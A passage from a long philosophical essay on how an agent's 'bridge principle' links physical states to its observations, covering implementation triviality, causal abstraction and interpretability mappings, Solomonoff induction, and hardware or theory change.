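Chalmers objects that Putnam's labels describe only what the object happened to do. An automaton's table specifies what follows each state however the system gets into it, so "if the object is in A, it goes into B" must hold as a law, not just describe what happened during seven minutes. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates this with multiplication. One run that matches 3 × 3 = 9 does not show that a device multiplies, because the device must also be such that it would have given the right answers to other inputs.

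The rock in the sun fails this stricter test, because a cloud could have stopped it from getting from r₁ to r₂. The rock also fails because Putnam's recipe assigns no physical state to an automaton state that does not occur in the run. If C leads to D in the automaton's table, the test requires a physical state of the rock that counts as C and leads to one that counts as D, whether or not C occurs in the run.

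Chalmers then shows that an object needs only two simple parts, a clock and a dial, to get around both problems. The clock reliably goes through a long series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Let [i, j] be the state in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j. With the dial at 1, the object goes through [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on, and we label these first three states A, B and A. We then label [1, 2] as C and [2, 2] as D. The dial was never at 2, but if it had been, the object would have gone from C to D as the table requires.

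Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, not that clocks have minds. In such an automaton, each state always leads to the same next state. When an automaton has inputs, the next state also depends on the input. The calm robot becomes alert if there is heat and stays calm if there is none, whereas a clock does the same thing in either case.

But inputs alone are not enough. Suppose an object has a dial and a memory that records every input. After "no heat, heat, heat", the memory is in a state that no other series of inputs produces, so we can map that state to whichever state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. The object still has to produce the right outputs, but its inner workings hardly matter. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs 0 with one that checks whether each input is a prime number and then outputs 0 either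 way. With a dial and an input memory, the first machine implements the second, although nothing in it checks for primes.

### States with parts

A state in these automata, such as "alert", has no internal structure, but the states of a computer or a brain have many parts that affect each other. Chalmers therefore proposes combinatorial-state automata, in which a state is a list of substates, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and the table specifies how each new substate depends on the old ones and on the inputs. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each substate on the list. Every combination of substates, including those that never occur, must also lead to the changes the table specifies.

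This distinguishes the two robots with solar panels. Suppose the automaton has one substate for the latest bit and another for the belief about daylight, and the panel depends only on the belief. If someone set the region for the belief to "daylight" while the latest bit was 0, the panel would have to open. The robot with a direct wire has no such region to change. The demands grow quickly with the number of substates, because a system must respond correctly to every combination of them. An automaton with 30 two-valued substates has over a billion combinations.

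Chalmers found that some false implementations still pass. In one example, a system has three parts, and at every step each part stores a copy of everything all three contained, plus the new input. Every possible past then leaves a different record in every part, so we can label the records to fit any three-part automaton. However, each part at least triples in size at every step. After 100 steps it is at least 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, so no real system could work this way for long. Chalmers still wants to exclude such systems on principle. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition in the table, but leaves open how to define "uniform".

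Requiring separate regions may also be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves data around as space becomes free, so the robot's latest bit might have no fixed region. But we can't just drop the requirement, because then a system that implements an automaton with unitary states also implements the corresponding one with parts, and the extra structure no longer rules anything out.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the series of states the automaton actually goes through. This may be a problem for theories of consciousness, because it is odd to think that transitions that never happen could affect what a system feels. It matters less for a bridge principle, which has to assign probabilities to a 1 and a 0 before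 either arrives. We have to know the trace to label the rock's states, so the labels can't help us predict the trace.

Shagrir argues that a difficulty remains even if rocks are excluded, because the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once. In a simple case, a logic gate's output voltage is high only when both its input voltages are high. If high stands for 1, the gate computes "and", because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the same causal structure, the gate computes "or" if high stands for 0 and low for 1, because its output is then 1 when at least one input is 1.

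The robot faced the same ambiguity when it had to decide which bit a high voltage represents. Examining more of the chip will not resolve the ambiguity if we can swap the labels everywhere. But the system's inputs and outputs constrain the labels, as Putnam recognised. An open solar panel is the same physical event under either labelling, so the robot can at least identify the voltage that normally leads to an open panel.

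### Further limits on the mapping

Some philosophers require each physical state to cause the next. This excludes the rock, where r₁ does not cause r₂ because the sun does the heating. But almost every object has some causal structure, so it still carries out at least some computation.

The mechanistic account, which Gualtiero Piccinini and others defend, adds that the system must be made of parts with functions, and that processing the relevant states must be one of those functions. This explains how a system can make errors. Suppose a fault makes the robot's chip treat a 1 as a 0 once in a million steps. On a purely causal account, the chip perfectly implements a longer program that includes the fault, rather than its original program. On the mechanistic account, its function is to run the original program, and it occasionally fails. The robot would then have to know what its parts are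 for, which it may not be able to work out from their present physical state alone.

Other philosophers hold that only representations can take part in a computation. For an agent looking for a bridge principle, this view risks circularity. To find out which physical state amounts to "I see light", the robot would first have to know which of its physical states represent anything.

Neal Anderson and Piccinini have since proposed a "robust mapping account", which requires a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to (Kersten 2026, reviewing their book *The Physical Signature of Computation*). The rock fails because r₃ shows that the run has reached its third step, while A shows only that B comes next. The clock and dial fail for the same reason. Taken strictly, the condition might also exclude ordinary chips.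 If the robot's battery runs down during the day, the exact voltage on a wire also indicates how late it is.

*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) compares rival interpretations of a system by the simplicity of the mapping, provided that the mapping also preserves facts about what would have happened in other circumstances. The proviso is needed because "A at even temperatures and B at odd ones" is a very simple rule, so simplicity alone would not exclude the rock. Simplicity does penalise the long lists of labels needed to interpret a wall as running WordStar.

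### Causal abstraction

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) restate Chalmers's idea in the mathematics of causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from some of the others. Intervening on a model means overriding one or more of these rules, for example by holding a variable at a fixed value.

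Let L be a detailed model of a physical system and H a simpler model of an algorithm. One map, τ, takes the states of L to states of H, and another, ω, takes interventions on L to interventions on H. If Run gives the values that all the variables end up with, the condition is

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, if we intervene on the physical system and then abstract, we get the same result as if we abstract and then intervene. Suppose an engineer sets the robot's wire to 3 volts in the dark, and the motor opens the panel. We abstract this result to "panel open". Alternatively, we can abstract the intervention to "set the bit to 1" and run the algorithm, which also ends in "panel open".

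This condition does not specify where in the physical system each variable of the algorithm is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under all corresponding interventions without any correspondence between their parts. A constructive abstraction adds this correspondence by giving each variable of H its own block of variables in L. A bridge principle needs this extra information because it has to pick out the physical variables that make up an observation.

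Geiger and colleagues illustrate constructive abstraction with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, which is either "same" or "different". A natural algorithm calculates B₁, which is 1 if the first pair match, and B₂, which is 1 if the second pair match. Its answer, C, is 1 if B₁ = B₂.

In a simplified version of their example, a small neural network receives four inputs, each 0 or 1, and has four hidden units:

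h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The network's output is y = |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄|. We map h₁ and h₂ to B₁ = 1 when they are equal, map h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way, and map y to C = 1 when y is 0. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the hidden units are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the output is 1, so C = 0, which is correct because only the second pair of inputs matches. We then replace h₁ and h₂ with the values they would have had if the first pair of inputs had matched, which are 0 and 0. The output becomes 0, so C = 1. Setting B₁ to 1 in the algorithm also gives C = 1, so the network and the algorithm agree.

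Real networks rarely have a separate group of neurons for each variable in an algorithm. When Geiger and other colleagues trained networks on the puzzle, they could not find separate groups for B₁ and B₂. They found the algorithm only after rotating the space of neuron values, so that each new variable was a weighted sum of many neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define implementation in two steps. We first re-describe the physical system in new variables without losing any information, and then look for a constructive abstraction. Under this definition, whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which re-descriptions we allow.

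### Every network, every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we place no limits on how a network's states are mapped to an algorithm's variables, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any neural network that performs the task, under a few further assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, and the network must be big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input, and every possible output must be reachable from some values of that layer. The interventions are limited to values that some input could have produced.

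The last two assumptions about layers show how this result is possible. An unrestricted mapping can recover the whole input from a layer, calculate what the algorithm would do with it, and select values for the layer that lead to the right output. The mapping may then perform all of the algorithm's computation. This is a much stronger version of Putnam's argument because these mappings also give the right results for interventions, so they can't be excluded, as the rock was, by requiring the right counterfactuals.

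Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such mappings in practice. They measured how often a network's output after an intervention matched the algorithm's. On the puzzle with two pairs, rotations and reflections worked well in the early layers of a trained network but much less well in the third. Flexible non-linear mappings worked almost perfectly in every layer. With these mappings, the outputs matched over 80 per cent of the time even in an untrained network with random weights.

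A second experiment used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet the researchers found non-linear mappings from the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for all the models before any training. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained larger model, and their success roughly followed the model's progress at the task.

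Even with the flexible mappings, the score stayed at about 50 per cent for an algorithm that simply copies the first object of the puzzle into an inner variable, probably because the mappings were still not powerful enough. A mapping also did badly when Sutter and colleagues fitted it with one set of names and tested it with another.

Sutter and colleagues accept that allowing only linear mappings avoids the trivial result, but they cite evidence that some networks store information in non-linear ways, which this limit would miss. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear mappings can also mislead, because some link causally unrelated features that together behave like the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less prone to this, but they failed on tasks that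 needed a more flexible mapping.

Performance on new cases seems a better guide than the form of the mapping. Geiger and colleagues accept even an unrestricted mapping as a minimal kind of implementation, since we can use it to control the system. But they deny that it always explains what the system does. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by checking each pair for sameness, we can expect the child to solve it with arrows too. We might not be able to predict this from a mapping fitted to faces alone.

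An agent has a particular reason to use this standard, because it needs its bridge principle to predict future data. It can fix a mapping using its early observations and then test it on later ones. The labels for r₁ to r₄ fail immediately, because they contain no rule for r₅. But the later observations have to differ enough from the early ones to reveal a bad mapping. The mappings of Sutter and colleagues often did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with new names.

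### June Ku's proposal

June Ku has tried to write out a complete test of this kind for human brains. Ku's proposal, MetaEthical.AI, aims to define an AI's goal in terms of human values, and to do that it must identify the decision algorithm a person's brain implements before asking what the person values. Ku wrote the proposal as a program for an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it.

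For each brain, the program searches for a decision algorithm that is isomorphic to the brain's causal processes, meaning that its parts depend on each other as the corresponding parts of the brain do. The match must hold for the brain's responses to all possible inputs, which rules out Putnam's rock. Among the algorithms that match, the program favours those that compress the brain's behaviour into a short description. It also favours charitable interpretations, in which the brain's beliefs and preferences are coherent and its actions are a sensible way to satisfy those preferences.

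The light-sensor robot, which opens its panel when it receives a 1, illustrates what each criterion contributes. One interpretation is that it takes a 1 as a sign of daylight and wants energy. Another is that it takes a 1 as a sign of daylight but wants to waste energy and always acts against its own wishes, though charity counts against this. A third is that it takes a 1 as a sign of darkness and wants to waste energy. On this interpretation, the robot would be coherent and would pursue its goal efficiently, and its algorithm would be just as short.

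Ku's account of meaning may help with this last case. In this account, sense data refer first to their own occurrence, and other concepts get their meaning from logical and causal relations to sense data. If a belief that follows a 1 is about whatever usually causes 1s, then it is about daylight. The idea that a datum refers to its own occurrence also resembles the final item in the robot's bridge principle, where the robot has to take a state of its chip as its own observation of a 1.

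The program is too large to run, and it also relies on the length of the shortest description, which is uncomputable. Ku suggests that a finite approximation could replace it. The criteria can also conflict, in which case the result depends on their weights. Compression can rule out mappings like those of Sutter and colleagues only if it counts the length of the mapping as well as the length of the algorithm. Otherwise, a short algorithm could fit almost any brain through an enormously complicated mapping. Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead uses a formula called the bridge transform to determine which computations the world runs.

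### Is there a fact of the matter?

Some philosophers think no test could succeed, because there is nothing for it to find. According to Fresco (2014), in *The triviality "account" examined*, arguments like Putnam's and Searle's imply there is no fact of the matter about what digital computation is. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) discusses a recent version by Lerchner, who points out that we could read one changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as a series of stock prices, and that nothing in the voltage favours either reading. Lerchner concludes that computation requires a conscious being to assign the symbols.

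Ma and Kanai reply that this confuses interpretation with implementation. Calling a voltage "1" is a convention, but whether that voltage switches the next transistor is not. They propose that a genuine computational property must stay the same when we relabel a system's variables, as the angles of a triangle do when we swap the axes of a graph. It must also show up in how the system responds to interventions.

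This is a good answer to Lerchner's example, because a single voltage curve doesn't show what would have happened at a different voltage. It is less effective against the result of Sutter and colleagues, whose mappings give the right results under intervention. To exclude those mappings, Ma and Kanai need a principled way to divide the system into parts. They accept that scientists have to choose the parts, but insist that experiments constrain the choice. They would then use the system's dynamics to set the level of detail, for instance by choosing the level at which interventions reveal most about what the system will do next. An opponent can still ask why that measure is the right one.

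Curtis-Trudel (2024) holds in *Computation in Context* that even if every system implements every computation under some way of regarding it, the context usually makes one way salient, and claims about implementation are far from trivial relative to that way. For example, once engineers agree that more than 2 volts counts as a 1, they can be wrong about what a chip computes.

The robot has no engineers to supply the context. To show that there is a fact about its observations, someone would have to state in advance a rule for which mappings are allowed and apply it unchanged to each new machine. The rule would have to exclude the rock and the untrained network, and give the same answer however we label the states. It should also keep predicting the robot's data after a change of hardware. Several rules might meet these conditions. Two of them could give the same value for every bit the robot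 has received through its wire but differ on whether a patch of magnetism on a new machine would count as a 1. The robot could not use its past data to choose between them, so it would need another reason to favour one, such as simplicity.

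## What makes a bridge principle reusable

A bridge principle is reusable if an agent that learned it in one case can apply it unchanged in others. A simple rule often covers cases the robot has not met yet, which is one reason to prefer it. The robot might want to reuse a bridge principle in four ways.

At the very least, the robot needs a rule that holds at other times. A list that pairs each past moment with a bit has no entry for tomorrow, while "1 if the voltage is above 2 volts when the circuit samples the wire" applies to the first sample and the thousandth. The robot would also benefit from a rule that holds at other places and for other agents. With such a rule, if it knew the voltages inside a second robot across the field, it could work out what that robot was observing.

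A rule may also hold in other candidate worlds. The robot entertains many world models at once and needs a probability for its next bit from each of them. If one bridge β works with two rival theories of physics, m₁ and m₂, the length of the bridge cancels out when the robot compares their priors:

P(m₁, β) / P(m₂, β) = 2^(ℓ(m₂) − ℓ(m₁))

If each theory needs its own bridge, one theory can start out 1,024 times as probable as an equally simple rival just because its bridge is ten bits shorter. The last kind of reuse is on other hardware, when the robot runs the same program but different materials carry its data.

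These four kinds of reuse overlap. According to a comment on *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, it can be hard to decide whether a bridge hypothesis concerns another agent or one's future self. A robot about to copy its program to a new machine could think of the copy as either, and would want the same rule in both cases.

An engineer can make a rule more reusable by turning changeable conditions into inputs. Csaky observes that the usual POMDP notation hides these conditions inside the observation function, and instead writes them as separate arguments. A camera that can point in four directions and have three degrees of dirt on its lens then needs one function rather than twelve tables. Csaky's notation still allows the function itself to change between steps, so reusing it over time also requires assuming that only its arguments change.

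### Physics, locator and reading rule

The robot's original bridge principle mentions the point x, where that robot's wire is, so it cannot apply to any other robot. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a November 2025 online essay about Solomonoff induction (SI), describes a model that avoids this problem. The model has three parts: a complete physics, a bridge that gives the observations at any chosen region of space-time, and a pointer to one particular region. We can call the bridge the reading rule and the pointer the locator. The locator is the agent's theory of who it is.

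Let S be the modelled history of the world, λₙ the region that the locator picks out for the nth observation, and S[λₙ] whatever the model contains in that region. The reading rule r then gives the observation:

oₙ = r(S[λₙ])

For the robot, λₙ is a short piece of wire at the nth moment of sampling, and the rule r is "1 if the voltage is above 2 volts, and 0 otherwise". The rule receives a region's contents but not its location, so it must give the same answer for any two regions with the same contents. If we shifted the whole modelled world and the locator ten metres east, every bit would stay the same. The essay compares this to how a law of physics holds everywhere. Because the coordinates are in the locator, the robot can apply the same rule to another robot's wire.

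An agent that only predicts its own data does not strictly need this division. According to the essay, Solomonoff induction could work with only physics and a single function from the world to the agent's observations. The division becomes useful when the robot drives across the field, because its locator changes while its reading rule stays the same.

The essay leaves open whether a location should be a point or an area. The choice depends on the reading rule. A tiny piece of wire is enough for a rule about voltage, but a rule about what a state does needs an area large enough to include the parts the state affects.

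The locator also needs restrictions, because an unrestricted one could fit any data. To reproduce the bits 1, 0, 1, it could point to a wire with a high voltage, then one with a low voltage, then another with a high voltage. But recording these choices takes at least one bit per observation, so such a locator is no shorter than a list of the data. A locator that follows one piece of hardware has a fixed length, no matter how much data there is.

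### What it costs to find an observer

The observable universe has a volume of about 3.6 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres. Picking out one cubic millimetre of it by coordinates takes roughly 300 bits, and picking out one millisecond of the past 13.8 billion years takes roughly 70 more. Every observer therefore has a description length that depends on how hard the observer is to find.

Hal Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, built a theory of observers on this idea. The "UD" is the universal distribution, which extends Solomonoff's weights from programs to the information patterns they print. Finney suspects that observers like us get most of their weight from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. If these parts take n and m bits, the program contributes 2^(−(n+m)) to the observer's weight. Both parts can be short compared with a program that contains a full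 description of the observer.

Under the absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA), you are more likely to be an object with a high weight. The number of bits needed to find an observer therefore affects which observer you should expect to be, as well as which physics you should believe.

Finney's selecting part combines the locator with the reading rule. If we separate them, the physics and the reading rule cancel when we compare two observers in the same world, and only the lengths of their locators matter:

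weight of observer 1 / weight of observer 2 = 2^(ℓ(λ₂) − ℓ(λ₁))

Two copies of a robot get equal weights if their locators are equally long. But if one copy's chip fills a thousand times the volume of the other's, its locator is about ten bits shorter, so it gets about a thousand times the weight. It is hard to see why an agent should expect to be the robot with the larger chip.

Finney also admits that his assumption seems to allow that you might be a table or the number 3, and he restricts it to objects with a nature and complexity like our own. The reading rule in the three-part model could provide this restriction. A rule that only tests for 2 volts returns a 0 for a table, as it does for a sensor in the dark. A rule that tests for a state with certain effects on beliefs and actions would return no observation, because a table has no such state.

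An agent can also locate itself by a landmark, which may take fewer bits to specify than coordinates but be less reliable. One commenter on *What does Solomonoff induction say about brain duplication* imagines a few trillion identical computers, each running Solomonoff induction on different input, with a tiny black hole beside one of them. If there are four trillion computers, numbering them takes about 42 bits. Suppose that "the one next to the black hole" takes only 20. The computer beside the hole will then favour the landmark over its number by 2²², or about four million to one. If someone moves the hole, this computer will predict that it will receive the input of whichever computer the hole is now beside. Its own input will soon correct the mistake, but too late if it had to decide beforehand whether to let someone move the hole.

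A locator that follows a particular lump of matter would avoid this mistake, but it would fail if the program moved to another machine. Even if the robot knew the new machine was within a kilometre of the old one, it would need about 62 bits to pick out the right cubic millimetre. Moving to new hardware can therefore require a new locator as well as a new reading rule.

### A photochemical sensor

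Suppose the robot's owner replaces its light sensor and the first stage of its chip with a photochemical unit. Light changes the shape of pigment molecules, as it does in the human retina. Once more than half have changed, a chain of reactions raises the robot's confidence that there is daylight, which makes it more likely to open its panel. A wire no longer carries the bit. If the pigment instead only switched the voltage on the old wire, the robot could keep its bridge and revise only its physics.

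An enumerated bridge might list a voltage above 2 volts on a wire and a pulse in a glass fibre, but have no entry for pigment. If the list ends with "otherwise 0", the robot will expect 0s even at noon. If it ends with "otherwise no observation", the robot will expect its data to stop.

The owner could help by leaving both sensors in place for a day. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* points out that a bridge hypothesis can link two sensory channels directly, as in "I see yellow whenever I taste isoamyl acetate". The robot could likewise learn which pigment signal goes with a 1 from the wire without understanding the chemistry, but it would gain an entry for only one new material.

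A physical bridge that identifies a 1 with a high voltage also fails, because a physical bridge is reusable only on hardware that shares the property it refers to. The pigment cell contains some small voltages, but if none of them reaches 2 volts, the robot will expect only 0s. A broader rule about absorbed photons could cover both sensors, since silicon and pigment both respond to light by absorbing photons. But leaves absorb photons too, and a copy of the program that reads its bits from a disk may absorb none.

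A functional bridge identifies a 1 by its effects on the robot's beliefs and actions, so the changed pigment counts as a 1 as long as the new unit passes a suitable test for implementation. The robot can therefore predict its data before receiving any from the new unit. But it needs to know much more about how the unit works than a simple voltage test would require.

| | Other times | Other agents | Other candidate worlds | Other hardware |
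|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerated | While the agent has a listed realiser | Agents with listed realisers | Worlds that contain the listed realisers | Only after someone adds an entry |
| Physical | While the property carries the data | Agents whose data depend on the same property | Worlds that contain the property | Only if the new hardware shares the property |
| Functional | While some state has the role | Agents with a state in the same role | Worlds with the right causal structure | Any hardware that has a state in the role |

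### Forty bits or two hundred

To see how simplicity affects the choice between these bridges, suppose that each realiser on a list takes 40 bits to describe and a single functional rule takes 200 bits. These numbers are invented and leave out the locator, which every bridge needs.

| Realisers to cover | Length of the list | Length of the functional rule | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 bits | 200 bits | 2¹⁶⁰ to 1 for the list |
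| 4 | 160 bits | 200 bits | 2⁴⁰ to 1 for the list |
| 5 | 200 bits | 200 bits | even |
| 6 | 240 bits | 200 bits | 2⁴⁰ to 1 for the functional rule |

With one realiser, the functional rule starts out about 10⁴⁸ times less probable than the list. Even after the robot has used four kinds of hardware, the odds are about a trillion to one against the functional rule. If the list ends with "otherwise no observation", the robot is almost certain that switching to a fifth kind of hardware would end its observations.

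Suppose the robot's owner moves it anyway, and the data continue. The list of four is now refuted, and the shortest list that still fits has five entries and is as long as the functional rule. If these are the only two candidates left, the robot gives each a probability of 0.5 before a sixth move: the functional rule, which predicts what it will observe on the new hardware, and the list, which predicts no data. If the sixth kind of hardware works, the functional rule leads the best remaining list by a trillion to one, so the robot has gone from near-certainty that the rule is false to near-certainty that it is true in two moves.

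A commenter on *What does Solomonoff induction say about brain duplication* expects a real Solomonoff inductor to make the same kind of mistake. If someone destroys a camera and rebuilds it from different materials with a similar function, the shortest rules that fit the earlier data probably predict that the data will stop. The rebuilt system would then receive more data and reject those rules.

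*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which proposes a formal theory of how an agent inside the world should learn, considers a reason not to worry about a bridge's length. A Solomonoff inductor makes only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes before it predicts as well as any thousand-bit program. A camera can supply far more data than that in a second, so an agent should quickly learn even a complicated bridge.

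This seems right for the hardware the agent already has. But mistakes help the agent choose between two rules only where the rules make different predictions. On a single wire, the 40-bit rule and the 200-bit rule predict the same bits, so even a thousand years of data would leave the odds at 2¹⁶⁰ to 1. To get evidence for the functional rule, the agent has to change its hardware or learn from agents built differently.

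A bridge principle that works on six kinds of hardware isn't guaranteed to work on a seventh, just as a million green pieces of jadeite don't guarantee that nephrite is green. Several functional rules might also agree about the first six and disagree about the seventh, because they describe the functional role at different levels of detail.

### Does simplicity count against computationalism?

Computationalism is the view that what it is like to be something depends only on the computations it implements. If so, a perfect digital simulation of a brain would have the same experiences as the brain. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* mainly compares this view with the theory that experience is a fairly simple physical phenomenon, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field. Computationalism corresponds to a functional reading rule, and the rival theory to a physical one.

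The essay reconstructs an argument from a talk by the blogger cube_flipper. It has five premises:

1. Solomonoff induction is a good standard of rational belief.
2. To predict observations in our universe, we should use a model made up of physics, a reading rule and a locator.
3. Functional reading rules are more complex than physical ones.
4. Physical reading rules fit the data of experience at least as well as functional ones.
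5. Our theory of conscious experience should be the same as our theory of reading rules.

It follows that we should prefer a physical theory of consciousness to a computational one. The essay describes this conclusion as hard to accept, but the premises as hard to reject.

The author doesn't think Solomonoff induction is exactly the right standard and prefers Garrabrant induction, which suits agents with limited computing power and more readily uses separate theories for separate topics. But the argument needs only the preference for simple theories, which would be difficult to give up. A more serious problem for the first premise is the choice of reference machine. On a machine with a built-in instruction for testing whether matter implements a program, the functional rule might be shorter than the physical one. Enough data would ordinarily outweigh such a difference between machines, but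 data from a single body cannot.

One objection to the second premise is that the shortest program might mix its physics with its reading instructions. The author replies that we could probably still separate them by taking the code apart. Applying the reading rule to other locations is a larger assumption, because an agent could predict its own data without doing so. The assumption is more natural for someone who already believes that other people's experiences are real and wants a theory that covers them.

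Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. A physical rule has to pick out a pattern in a field, while a functional rule has to start from the same physics and then interpret what is happening, perhaps through many layers. In a computer, electrical components form logic gates, the gates run machine code, and the machine code runs programs in other languages. Computationalists don't think the number of layers makes any difference to experience, but if the reading rule has to describe each layer, each added layer makes the rule longer.

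A short general definition of implementation would remove the need to describe the layers. It would state the conditions that a mapping from matter to a computation has to meet, and the program would search for a mapping that meets them. The search might take an enormous amount of time, but that wouldn't lower the program's weight, which depends only on its length in Solomonoff induction. The author has a strong intuition that such a definition exists, but concedes that nobody has found it and that it might be uncomputable, in which case Solomonoff induction would treat it as infinitely long.

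Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, denies that symbolic computation is intrinsic to physics, so he would expect the search to fail. The essay repeats a remark by Mahmoud Ghanem that suggests how much we would then have to reject: if the problem of implementation has no solution, we shouldn't believe computationalism even about computers.

Even a short definition might not be enough to refute the third premise. Both kinds of rule take the physics as their input, and it is hard to believe that any test for a computation could be shorter than an instruction to read a field's strength. The invented figures already assume a fairly short definition for the functional rule, which still starts out much longer than the field-reading rule, at 200 bits against 40.

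A better reply comes from a commenter on the essay, who imagines a future in which the material of one's body changes constantly while the abstract machine it implements stays the same. A physical theory would then need a new clause for every material, unlike a computational theory. With the invented figures, the functional rule would be shorter from the sixth material onwards. The commenter adds that a physical theory could save bits by using the same abstract machine in all its clauses, but wonders whether such a theory would then count as computationalist.

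The author is sympathetic, but points out that a defender of the physical theory would reject the description of the case, because on that theory experience changes with the material and people who think theirs has stayed the same are mistaken. The fourth premise leads to the same disagreement. Suppose surgeons could alter the electromagnetic field in someone's brain without changing the computation. Cube_flipper would welcome the experiment and expects to have a different experience, while the author expects no difference. If the subject reported no difference, a defender of the physical theory could still say the report was mistaken.

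An agent that only needs to predict its data can settle the matter more easily. If the pigment gives the robot's program a 1, the robot has observed a 1, and a physical rule that predicted a 0 was wrong. Whether the new 1 feels different may be a further question, but the robot can predict the next bit without answering it. Changing the hardware is therefore a fair test of a bridge principle for data, even if it is not a decisive test of a theory of consciousness.

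The fifth premise excludes theories such as "a physical rule for me and a functional rule for everyone else". It also leads to an argument for physical rules. Cube_flipper points out that if one configuration of the electromagnetic field is the experience of red, it is red for everybody. A functional theory seems to leave open which pattern of bits is another person's red, because we could swap 1 and 0 throughout a description of the same computation. This is less of a problem for the robot, whose 1 is whichever state tends to open the panel. It may be a greater problem for colours if two of them have very similar effects on a person's beliefs and behaviour.

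### Could a bridge cost nothing?

Some functionalists reply that the right bridge follows logically from the physics and so adds no bits. A program that contains the laws governing water molecules doesn't need an extra line to make ice float. Similarly, if an observation is a state with a certain role, a complete physics determines which states are observations. The bridge would also have to be the same for everyone, since what follows logically from the physics cannot vary between people.

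An implied bridge of this kind still requires reading instructions. The laws of arithmetic imply that there are 25 prime numbers below 100, but a program that has to print 25 still needs instructions to count them. Likewise, a simulation of the whole field still needs instructions to find one robot and print its data.

Implied bridges nevertheless expose a weakness in the argument against computationalism. If we count only the bits needed to specify the world, an implied functional bridge adds none, and the third premise is false. If we also count the bits needed to print one agent's data, the premise may be true, but the extra bits measure how hard it is to extract the data. We would need another reason to treat them as evidence about what consciousness is. A commenter on the essay similarly objects that a bridge belongs to our description of the world rather than to the world itself.

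### When the agent replaces its physics

A bridge can stop working even if the agent's hardware never changes, because the agent may adopt a theory that lacks the bridge's quantities. In the discussion below *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger imagines engineers at the start of the twentieth century who build "made of atoms" into a machine's idea of the physical, so that it can think only about arrangements of atoms. He asks which of our assumptions a machine should likewise be free to revise. Another participant suggests we might live in a simulation run from a universe whose rules are nothing like modern physics. Bensinger doubts engineers could make a machine open to every such possibility, since they would first have to decide what counts as a world.

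An agent can sometimes keep its old bridge by combining it with a reduction of the old theory to the new one. Let ρ be a map that takes each state s′ of the new theory to the corresponding state of the old one. The new bridge is then

β_new(o | s′) = β_old(o | ρ(s′))

Suppose the robot used to think of electricity as a continuous fluid, and now believes in electrons. Its input wire ends in a tiny capacitor with a capacitance C of 10⁻¹⁵ farads. If N electrons are missing from one plate and e is the size of an electron's charge, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, the voltage is

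V = Ne/C

The old bridge gave a 1 for any voltage above 2 volts. The equation V = Ne/C converts 2 volts to about 12,500 missing electrons, so the new bridge gives a 1 if more than about 12,500 electrons are missing. The robot needed no new data to work this out. The equation is a bridge principle in Ernest Nagel's sense because it connects two theories, and the robot has joined it to a bridge principle that connects a theory to its data. The reduction makes the combined bridge longer, but the robot probably needs it anyway to explain why its old theory worked so well.

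The old theory doesn't have to be exactly right. If the reduction gives the voltage to within 0.01 volts, and the wire is always close to either 0.2 or 3 volts, the error never changes a bit. Nearer the threshold, the robot can replace the single value ρ(s′) with a probability for each voltage:

β_new(o | s′) = Σᵥ β_old(o | v) P(v | s′)

This method requires the old quantity to have a definite value, or at least a definite probability for each value, in every state that matters. Voltage doesn't always meet this condition. In a changing magnetic field, the voltage between two points can depend on the measurement path, so "the voltage at the sensor" may have no single value. The combined bridge would be undefined in those states, and the robot would have to extend it.

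Sometimes the new theory contains nothing that corresponds to the old quantity. Physicists once thought of heat as a fluid called caloric, and a bridge that referred to the density of caloric would have had nothing to refer to in the theory that replaced it. An agent could look for whatever plays the role of caloric in the new theory, but it would then be replacing its physical bridge with a functional one. A bridge that was functional from the start would still work as long as the new theory had states that depended on each other in the way the bridge specified.

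The agent may have to translate its locator too. In Newton's physics, "now" is the same moment everywhere, whereas in Einstein's, observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. A locator that used universal time would therefore need revision, but one that counted the ticks of the robot's own clock would not. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* reports secondhand that supporters of physical theories of consciousness look for reading rules that respect this kind of invariance.

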